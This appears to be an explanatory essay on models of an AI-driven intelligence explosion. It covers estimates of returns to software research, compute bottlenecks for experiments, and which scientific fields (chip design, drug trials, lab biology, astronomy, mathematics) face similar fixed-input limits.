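For experiments, η depends on how large the experiments have to be. A test on a model of fixed capability needs less computing power as training becomes more efficient, so η is again 1. But suppose an idea can be judged only by a test that uses at least 1% of the computing power of the laboratory's largest training run. More efficient algorithms make the test and the full run more powerful by the same proportion, so the laboratory can run no more tests than before, and η is zero.

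Training the next model benefits from a more efficient algorithm in a third way. The laboratory can train a better model in the same time, an equally good one sooner, or a somewhat better one somewhat sooner.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems could do all AI software research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. In their example, a single AI system writes one research paper a month. After two months and two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and progress is slowing. If it takes three, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

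Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. They measure software by how much work AI can do on a given set of chips, so η is 1 by definition and r equals λ/β. Because people have done nearly all the research until now, comparing the historical growth of software efficiency with that of human research gives an estimate of r.

For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raise these figures because improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts, add to the gains from more efficient training, and because measures of efficiency miss most new capabilities.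 That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all this progress took place while computing power was growing.

Both adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes both explosion and slowdown. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that automation might at first cut this to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and λ is 1. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take 3.4 months in total. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but software still becomes 13 times as efficient in the first year. Progress can therefore look dramatic for some time even as the feedback loop dies out.

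Eth and Davidson discuss two obstacles that could stop the loop even if r looks high enough. One is the computing power that experiments need. They reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less of it, so the same chips can run more experiments. They also suggest that researchers could rely more on small experiments, so that a project needs fewer large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

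The other obstacle is time, because training a leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest splitting each efficiency gain between faster training and better models. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

Shortening training runs uses up little of the gain from better software if growth accelerates slowly. In the running example with a β of 0.3, the growth rate rises by 15% each time technology doubles. For training runs to shorten at the same pace, about a sixth of each gain, counted in doublings, has to go into speed. Progress then blows up after 12 years instead of ten. This supports Eth and Davidson's view that retraining would delay an explosion without preventing it, but it requires training runs to keep getting shorter indefinitely. If they reached a minimum length, Ord's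 argument about generation time would apply, and progress could not blow up.

### How fast and how far

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this argument into a simulation. At the start, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. Research effort is a Cobb-Douglas combination of this labour and the computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. Better software raises the effective supply of researchers but not of experiments.

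The central estimate of r in the simulation comes from a chain of adjustments to the figure for image recognition:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
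| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Only the first number is estimated from data on research effort, so Davidson and Houlden give a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. The step from 4 to 3 deserves the most attention because it is the entire adjustment for having no extra computing power for experiments. If that step cut r by two thirds instead of a quarter, and the later steps reduced it by the same proportions as before, the final value of r would be about 0.5.

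Software cannot improve forever, and Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over the research. Part of this guess comes from comparing AI training with human learning. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, while training the first AI able to automate research might take 10^28. The rest depends on how far learning could improve on the brain, which is much harder to estimate. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches the limit. At the central values, r drops below 1 when software is roughly 70 times as efficient as at the start, which is about a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in factors of ten.

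Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to deliver three years' worth of overall AI progress.

Acceleration accounts for little of this result. The simulation starts with software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. If progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, the chances would be 60% and 17%. Acceleration matters more for short bursts. The simulation gives a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months, compared with 21% at a constant speed.

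The headline figures therefore depend mostly on how much a sudden abundance of labour would speed up research. Davidson and Houlden base their range for this speed-up partly on a survey of five researchers. The researchers' direct estimates imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates of the gains from each source imply 28 times.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

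Sceptics object that once automated researchers use the available chips perfectly, progress will slow unless the chips can run more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu look for evidence in how AI companies have divided their spending between staff and computing power.

They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of employees, their wages, the computing power used and the price of renting it. Their method assumes that a company tries to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the company responds by using 2% more computation per employee, the elasticity of substitution σ is 2.

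On this basis σ is 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power in research. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with frontier-scale experiments in place of computing power. For each company, they counted how many training runs as large as its own it could do with its research computing power. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that a company needs in fixed proportions.

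The answer reverses because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to the cost of employees. Computation became far cheaper, and companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But models grew so quickly that a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive. If companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, this suggests that they could not do without it.

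The two estimates differ by more than random error can explain. Even with wider margins of error that allow for guesswork in the data, the first stays above 1 and the second below it. Missing data are a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year.

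This assumption keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so we cannot learn from the data how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why that equation fits so closely.

The first estimate has a different weakness, because it ignores how software affects the price of an experiment. Better algorithms make a given experiment cheaper even when the price of computation stays the same. Correcting for this would bring σ closer to 1. For example, if each year computation got 39% cheaper relative to labour and algorithms became 2.7 times as efficient, an estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.5. In this calculation the correction cannot take σ below 1, so labour and computation remain substitutes.

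### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

The main dispute is whether better algorithms reduce the computing power that useful experiments need. Epoch AI's post recounts reports from developers of large models that many ideas work at a small scale but fail at a large one. Other ideas work only at a large scale. For example, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. If this is typical, a laboratory cannot replace a frontier-scale experiment with many small ones.

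Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks replies that this argument would also have predicted a slowdown in software progress over the past ten years, which did not happen. In that period, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. This is good evidence that research progress does not depend in strict proportion on the number of such experiments. It is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because researchers in those years also had ever larger machines, and some of the ideas they found may have been easy to find only because nobody had worked at that scale before.

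The model shows how much depends on this dispute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in an article for Epoch AI, estimated r for language models at 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21, according to Tadepalli. They also put computing power at about two thirds of research spending. In a competitive market, that share equals the weight of computing power in a Cobb-Douglas function. The table starts from these two figures and assumes that η is 1 for running automated researchers:

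| η for experiments | r if ρ is 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | Long-run r if ρ is below 0 (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0 |

Progress accelerates if η for experiments is above about 0.3 in the Cobb-Douglas case, or above about 0.5 with complements. Ho and Whitfill calculated the Cobb-Douglas case with no stretching, in which r falls by two-thirds. Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments reduced r by only a quarter for the same reason.

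The weight of two thirds may be too high. In a survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40%. With λ at 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, this implies a weight of about 0.37. That would make r 1.19 in the Cobb-Douglas case even if software did not stretch experiments at all. But these were guesses about a moderate shortage, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers as before would face a far more severe one.

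### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli instead studies only the use of chips to run automated researchers. The stocks of chips and human researchers are both fixed. Research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do some of them but never quite all.

Better software raises efficiency, the work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, in proportion to A^η. It also raises capability, the share of tasks AI can perform, so the share left to people shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ), where μ measures how quickly better technology extends automation.

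With unlimited automated labour, the human staff would set the limit on research. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, that limit rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Growth accelerates without end only if the values for efficiency and capability are both above 1, because the lower one determines the long-run path. If only efficiency improves fast enough, automated researchers become very good at their own tasks, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add to the number of automated researchers.

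Efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For effort, Tadepalli uses the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates that differ enormously. Dividing each by the growth of staff shows how much the choice matters:

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Weight | Returns if used alone |
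|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | | 1.07 |

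The cost of running a model is the relevant measure here, but the estimate of it covers only a few openly available models over about a year and a half. The training measures cover roughly a decade, but training is a different task from running a model. Tadepalli's central value is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power for training. Tadepalli then calculates from the task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the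 horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people.

At a σ of 0.61, capability returns are 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). The 60% figure is fragile because it rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Even so, capability returns stay above 1 when any single input takes the least favourable value in Tadepalli's range, and fall below 1 only if several inputs are unfavourable together.

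Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. In 49% of them, both conditions held and growth exploded. Capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not in 37%, efficiency did but capability did not in 7%, and both fell short in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations.

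Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than learning everything else together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

The model leaves out the computing power used for experiments and training, and Tadepalli describes it as a theory of AI labour rather than a full account of chips in research. If experiments are another complement, they add a third condition, which can only lower the 49% share. Other simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is. In the model, people always keep some tasks, and an AI with far better judgement than any human researcher counts only as a more efficient one.

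### How much of the measured progress came from research?

All these estimates rely on poor measurements of software progress. Epoch AI's post collects estimates of that progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about tenfold, with a probable range of twofold to fiftyfold. Many studies of r assume a threefold gain. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort had grown at the rate they assume, r would be about twice as high as they report.

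But some of the measured progress may have come from larger machines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose experiments the post describes, compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To reach the same performance, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at 10^15 training operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage roughly quadrupled as computation grew thirtyfold.

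If that relation held generally, the recent growth in training compute, about 4.5-fold a year, would raise measured efficiency by 87% a year with no new research. With a fixed stock of chips, this gain would stop. The figure of 1.09-fold a year for innovations that help equally at every scale comes from the same research.

That low figure is probably too pessimistic for a fixed stock. A laboratory with a huge number of chips could still discover a design that works especially well at its present scale and get the whole benefit at once, losing only the additional benefit from later growth. The size of the effect is also very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from experiments with at most 10^18 operations to models trained with 10^23. And the effect can't explain all the improvement in models, because they have improved over periods when training compute hardly grew.

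Better data may account for much of the rest. Developers now filter their training text carefully, generate more of it with other models and pay for specialised exercises. They also use distillation, where a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to run automated researchers, but it helps far less when a laboratory wants to train a model better than any it already has.

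Data could still help the loop overall. If automated researchers can write better training exercises for their successors, progress may depend less on large experiments than the history of model designs suggests. But if the best data have to come from human experts, their time becomes another fixed input.

Ho and Whitfill point out that measures of research effort are just as doubtful. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from image recognition that every Transformer uses, and counting company staff misses academics. If academic research grew more slowly than company staff, so did total effort, and the true r is higher than the estimates based on company staff.

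Despite these disagreements, the overall forecasts are not far apart. Epoch AI's post predicts that computing power will be a strong bottleneck, but still gives a chance of about 15% that software will become 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Forethought's research note puts the chance of a gain that large without more chips at 10% to 40%.

### Getting more from each experiment

Even if an experiment always needs just as much compute, a better researcher can learn more from it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this skill in AI models with eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments one after another and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the comparison.

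Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the experimental computing power counts as twice as efficient. They evaluated 20 models released between 2023 and 2026 this way.

Greater efficiency of this kind makes the computing power for experiments go further, even if each experiment must be as large as before. If computing power has a weight of two thirds in the Cobb-Douglas function, doubling this efficiency would raise research effort once, by 59%. Lasting acceleration requires the efficiency to keep improving as software does.

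The thresholds for η show how fast a laboratory has to improve its use of experimental computing power. Suppose software as a whole improves tenfold a year and each experiment still needs as much computing power as before. If experiments and researchers are complements, the laboratory has to get about 3.4 times as much out of the same experimental computing power each year. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it has to get about twice as much. Only gains from better software count, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has no extra computing power for training newer models.

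The benchmark covers only part of a researcher's judgement, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models research problems instead of asking them to choose their own. The estimate of 1.89 may also already include some of any gain from better judgement, since human researchers get better at designing experiments too. Such gains cannot continue forever. If a laboratory learns nothing from nine out of ten of its experiments, avoiding all of them would let it run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Any further gain would have to come from experiments that use less compute or are more informative.

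## Which fields of research beyond AI does the model fit?

An AI laboratory's own discoveries make its chips more useful. Many other sciences also depend on something that money cannot quickly multiply, and most have far better tools than a generation ago, but their own discoveries do not necessarily improve those inputs or tools. Faster computers help a biologist study ageing in mice, for example, but the biologist's findings do not make computers faster.

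### Three tests for a field

The model applies to a field if some input is fixed over the forecast period and technology raises that input's effective supply. The field can accelerate by itself only if its own progress raises that supply.

Whether an input is fixed depends on the length of the forecast. Semiconductor factories take years to build, so chipmaking capacity is fixed in a two-year forecast but not in a twenty-year one.

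The source of the help matters because of how it enters the equation. Let A be the field's own technology level and B an outside technology, such as computing. If the effective supply of the fixed input is F × A^η × B^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the percentage rise in effective supply when B rises by 1%, then

(dA/dt)/A = δ F^λ A^(λη−β) B^(λε)

B acts just like a growing stock of the input. Suppose the field's own progress doesn't increase the input's effective supply, so η is zero, and computing improves by 40% a year. With λ at 0.5, β at 0.7 and ε at 1, the field's growth settles at about 29% a year. That growth accelerates if computing does, and fades if computing stops improving. The field's own discoveries never add to the acceleration, because the returns to research, r, are zero when η is zero. In Trammell's robot factory, by contrast, better robots help to build and test the next ones,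 so η is above zero.

Whether the model fits also depends on how broadly one defines a field. Two fields that improve each other's tools can form a feedback loop that neither has alone. This matters more when forecasting a whole economy than when forecasting one science.

### Why some fields have tighter bottlenecks

AI is now the most important outside technology for many sciences. How much it can speed them up depends on three quantities, according to Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole. Jones combines the tasks with a CES function and gives the laboratory a fixed budget, which it divides among tasks as well as it can. If AI becomes so productive that its tasks cost nothing, progress speeds up by a factor of

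u^(−1/(1−σ))

where u is the share of research spending that went on the tasks AI can't do. Jones mostly uses a ρ of −1, which makes σ 0.5 and the speed-up 1/u².

Machines and other non-labour inputs take up about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI accounts for half of that third, and only AI becomes infinitely productive while things like microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings don't improve, the factor is 1.44. Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines could speed up research 225-fold if they also took over 90% of what people do, but this again assumes infinitely productive microscopes and accelerators. If the inputs that make up half of the non-labour spending don't improve, the same formula gives a factor of about 18.

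In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, used a simpler example in which perfecting half of the tasks only doubles progress. The formula gives a factor of four when u is one half. The two results differ because a laboratory with a budget can move the money it saves to the other tasks, while in the example the other tasks stay as they were. The example is therefore closer to the case of a fixed input, where the speed-up is only 1/u:

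| Share of research that AI can't do | Speed-up if money buys more of the rest | Speed-up if the rest is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 25% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Fields differ mainly in u. Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is cognitive, but perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

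The value of ρ is uncertain. It comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found a ρ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. This is good evidence about teams of people, but it may not apply to how well clever analysis replaces an experiment. If AI can't do a quarter of a field's research and that quarter is fixed, the field could speed up fourfold at a ρ of −1, but 1,024-fold at a ρ of −0.2.

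Like Charles Jones, Benjamin Jones points out that computers sped up economists' calculations enormously without speeding up economics as much. But he concedes in the talk that nobody has a good measure of progress in economics, so the argument is strongest against claims of an enormous speed-up.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study that Jones led with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff, examines about 207,000 research sessions with the AI model Claude and adds scenarios for different fields. In statistics and computer science, present AI could roughly double research output, and automating every step that needs no physical work could raise it up to 15- or 16-fold, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Laboratory chemists and medical researchers used Claude less than would be expected from their numbers. Gathering data took 28.6% of research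 time across all fields but accounted for 11.5% of sessions in the general Claude apps.

This pattern fits the idea that physical work limits the use of AI, though habits and rules on confidential data could also contribute. The study covers only one company's product, and in a test on artificial transcripts, its classifier assigned about three in ten to the wrong task. Its scenarios show how far a field might jump with a given level of AI. They are not forecasts, and they don't show whether the field would keep accelerating after the jump.

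### Chip design

Chip design comes closest to the AI laboratory, because engineers design new chips on computers that run on earlier ones. Factories print chips on discs of silicon called wafers. If a factory can process 10,000 wafers a month and engineers double the number of transistors on each, the factory ships twice as many transistors with the same capacity. So η is 1 for factory capacity when A is measured in transistors.

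This loop has not been strong enough to make progress accelerate with human engineers. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for Moore's law already includes the help engineers got from better design software and faster computers, so growth would still have slowed with a constant workforce.

Automated engineers could change this because their number would depend on the supply of chips. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%. If automated engineers could do all the research and ran on chips from a fixed set of factories, these rates would give an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. But most of the growth in transistor counts came from finer manufacturing processes, which needed new equipment and real test wafers, rather than from cleverer circuit layouts. The estimate assumes that the need for equipment and test wafers would not slow automated engineers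 down.

Test runs are slow. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks to make on average, and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes. If each run takes 17 weeks, an engineer who needs the result of one before starting the next can do three a year. Faster chips don't shorten this wait, and more complex ones may lengthen it because they need more manufacturing steps.

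How much the wait matters depends on what engineers use the wafers for. If they can test a circuit fully in simulation and manufacture it once, the wait only delays when the better chip becomes useful, and growth can still accelerate if r is above 1. If they are developing a new manufacturing process and need many runs in sequence, the wait limits the research itself. Simulation works well for circuit design because engineers know the rules a circuit has to obey. It helps less when they don't yet know how a new material or machine will behave.

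A software improvement can also reach every existing chip within days, while a better chip design improves only new chips. Even a strong feedback loop in chip design would therefore start more slowly than one in software.

### Drug development

Testing a new drug requires patients and time to see whether they get better. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that companies spend $1.4 billion per approved drug, including failures but before the cost of capital, and that 69% of this goes on clinical trials. If AI made all the earlier research free and instant, the formula with a ρ of −1 gives 2.1 times as many drugs when companies can buy more trials, and 1.4 times as many when the number of suitable patients is fixed.

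The history of drug research gives reason for caution. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Yet the tools for early research improved over much of that time. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

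We would expect roughly this if early research and trials are complements and only early research improved. But it isn't a clean test, because Scannell and colleagues also blame stricter regulators and the growing stock of good, cheap drugs that any new one has to beat. The second cause is closer to a high β than to a bottleneck. The decline also ended around 2010, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote. The article attributes part of the recovery to better information about the causes of disease.

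That recovery suggests how technology might get more out of a fixed supply of patients. A biomarker is a measurable sign, such as a mutation in a tumour, that can show which patients are likely to respond to a drug. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, reported in 2016 that 25.9% of drugs whose trials selected patients this way went from first human tests to approval, compared with 8.4% of the others. If biomarkers caused the whole difference, they would triple the number of approved drugs from the same number of trials. They probably caused only part of it, because developers can use them mainly for diseases they already understand well.

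The same report found that about one in ten drugs entering human trials eventually won approval. Perfectly predicting which drugs will work could therefore raise approvals per trial only about tenfold. Any further gain would have to come from trials that need fewer patients or less time.

Better trial designs can let researchers test more drugs with the same number of patients. If researchers test four drugs in separate trials, each with its own comparison group, they need eight groups of patients, but with one shared comparison group they need five. The British RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments this way in 2020, and found within about three months that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It was this fast because it counted deaths within 28 days. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs commonly follow patients for 18 months because the disease progresses slowly, and more computing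 power doesn't speed up the disease.

A biomarker that reliably predicts how a patient will fare can shorten even such a trial, because researchers can measure it after a few months instead of waiting for the patient to decline. But first they have to show that it predicts the outcome, which usually takes long trials. Calendar time therefore has an η somewhat above zero, and this η rises as medicine learns more about a disease. Biomedical research produces these improvements itself, but slowly and one disease at a time.

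### Laboratory biology

Biologists have limited staff, bench space and animals, and technology has increased the effective supply of some research inputs far more than others. Breeding mice takes about as long as it did in 2001, but the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million that year to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. The same money therefore buys roughly 180,000 times as much sequencing.

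Biology's own discoveries account for part of the improvement. Laboratories copy DNA with an enzyme from bacteria that live in hot springs, and edit genes with CRISPR, a tool adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Researchers used to need several generations of breeding to produce a mouse with several altered genes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2013) used CRISPR to alter several genes at once in fertilised mouse eggs, which made most of that breeding unnecessary. A discovery about bacteria made the same animal facility more productive. But few discoveries in biology have such an effect, so the average η may be small. Much of the increase in effective supply also comes from computers and robots, which biologists get from other fields.

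AI has so far increased the supply of ideas more than the capacity to test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research in the past two years (Peter Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Nearly a quarter were limited by physical experiments or data collection, as were closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

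The model predicts a growing backlog when ideas become easier to generate but experiments don't become easier to run. But the backlog can also grow while testing improves. Suppose a laboratory used to generate ten ideas a month and test all ten. If AI raises those figures to 30 and 15, the backlog grows by 15 ideas a month even though the laboratory tests 50% more. So the survey shows which stage is falling behind, but doesn't give a value for η. Hall notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble that the study did not examine how good the waiting hypotheses were.

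Choosing well among those hypotheses would let the same laboratory confirm more of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a selection problem that begins before laboratory testing, because each simulation and each call to an AI model also costs money. If one hypothesis in ten is true and AI picks a set in which three in ten are, the same laboratory confirms three times as many. But about half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the extra successes may be worth less.

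### Can simulation replace experiments?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the need for physical experiments will hold back science less than people expect. AI systems doing research could develop theory, reanalyse existing data, and replace many experiments with simulations, for example in biochemistry, materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs move through the body. For the experiments still needed, a laboratory could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative ones.

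MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what it produced in one year. The estimate of hours seems far too high, because it would mean nearly two million people working full time on protein structures for all 80 years. Still, the program clearly replaced a great deal of slow work. They acknowledge that AlphaFold leaves out details that matter for how drugs work.

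AlphaFold also depended on earlier experiments, because DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. It made those experiments much more useful, which is a clear case of higher effective supply. Few other parts of biology have such a large and consistent record of experimental results. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Hall adds that bigger and more complex experiments need more complex simulations, and that the data to train them are hard to get.

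Laboratory scientists reply that most research time goes to steps that simulation cannot shorten. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman writes that winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, if the application succeeds at all, and that recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Mice need many months to breed, and for some diseases they have to grow old before an experiment yields its first useful result. Ethics boards, safety committees and lawyers add more months. By Amdahl's law, which Blekhman cites, faster reading and thinking can therefore do little to shorten a project.

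Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that went from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company achieved this speed by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This supports Blekhman's view that better AI was not enough. It also suggests that laboratories can remove much of the waiting by reorganising, which supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument.

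Some steps on Blekhman's list take a fixed time only because of how institutions work. A funding agency, for example, could decide to answer in four weeks. Other steps, such as waiting for mice to age, are fixed by biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of an institutional delay. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

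Suppose a project takes six years: one of thinking and analysis, two of grants and approvals, and three of animal experiments and trials. If AI does the thinking and analysis instantly, the project takes five years. If agencies also halve their delays, it takes four. If simulation then replaces half of the experimental work, it takes two and a half, or 2.4 times as fast as before. To go much faster, researchers would have to trust simulation for the final validation too. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing and replication are core to the scientific method and will need people at least in the short and medium term. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves accept that human drug trials can't easily go faster.

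Long projects slow a whole field mainly when each depends on the result of the one before it, or when they all compete for the same patients or instruments.

### Telescopes and particle accelerators

Time on a unique instrument is among the most fixed research inputs. A year has 8,760 hours, and astronomers asked for about 78,000 hours on the James Webb Space Telescope in its fourth annual round of observations. Building another such telescope would take decades and billions of dollars.

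Technology has nevertheless raised the effective supply of telescope time. Photographic plates recorded at most a few percent of the light that reached them, while modern digital detectors record up to about 90%. An old telescope with a new detector could collect in one night what used to take weeks. Engineers at Bell Labs invented the digital detector while working on computer memory, so most of this gain came from outside astronomy. Little further gain is possible, because a detector that records 90% of the light can improve by only another 11%.

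Astronomers have also gotten more out of their instruments by observing many objects at once. DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps the universe, uses 5,000 robotic positioners to measure the light from up to 5,000 objects in one exposure. Its builders drew on long experience with telescopes, but knowing more about galaxies doesn't generally make such machines easier to build. So η is probably close to zero if A measures knowledge of the universe. It is higher if A measures the quality of instruments, but astronomers want better instruments only as a means to that knowledge.

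Better analysis can still get more out of each observation. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare old results with new hypotheses and improve the design of the next experiment. This approach suits cosmology, which has whole families of theories to test against the same data. But if two theories predict the same result for every existing observation, researchers need a new observation to tell them apart.

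Computing has already changed particle physics in a similar way. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who found that computers transformed several important tasks in the field while people kept doing a large share of the others. New machines can also create tasks for people. For instance, a larger detector produces more data, and someone has to decide what to keep.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, the fixed input is mostly the time of experts who can tell whether a long proof is correct, since mathematicians need no laboratory. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the densest way to stack equal spheres. A panel of referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to write out the proof in a form that a computer could check step by step, which took until 2014. The result was more reliable, but at that time machine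 checking took far more expert time than it saved.

AI changes this calculation because it can write such formal proofs. An expert then only has to check that the formal statement means what it should. If the statement takes one page and the proof takes 100, the expert reads one page instead of 101.

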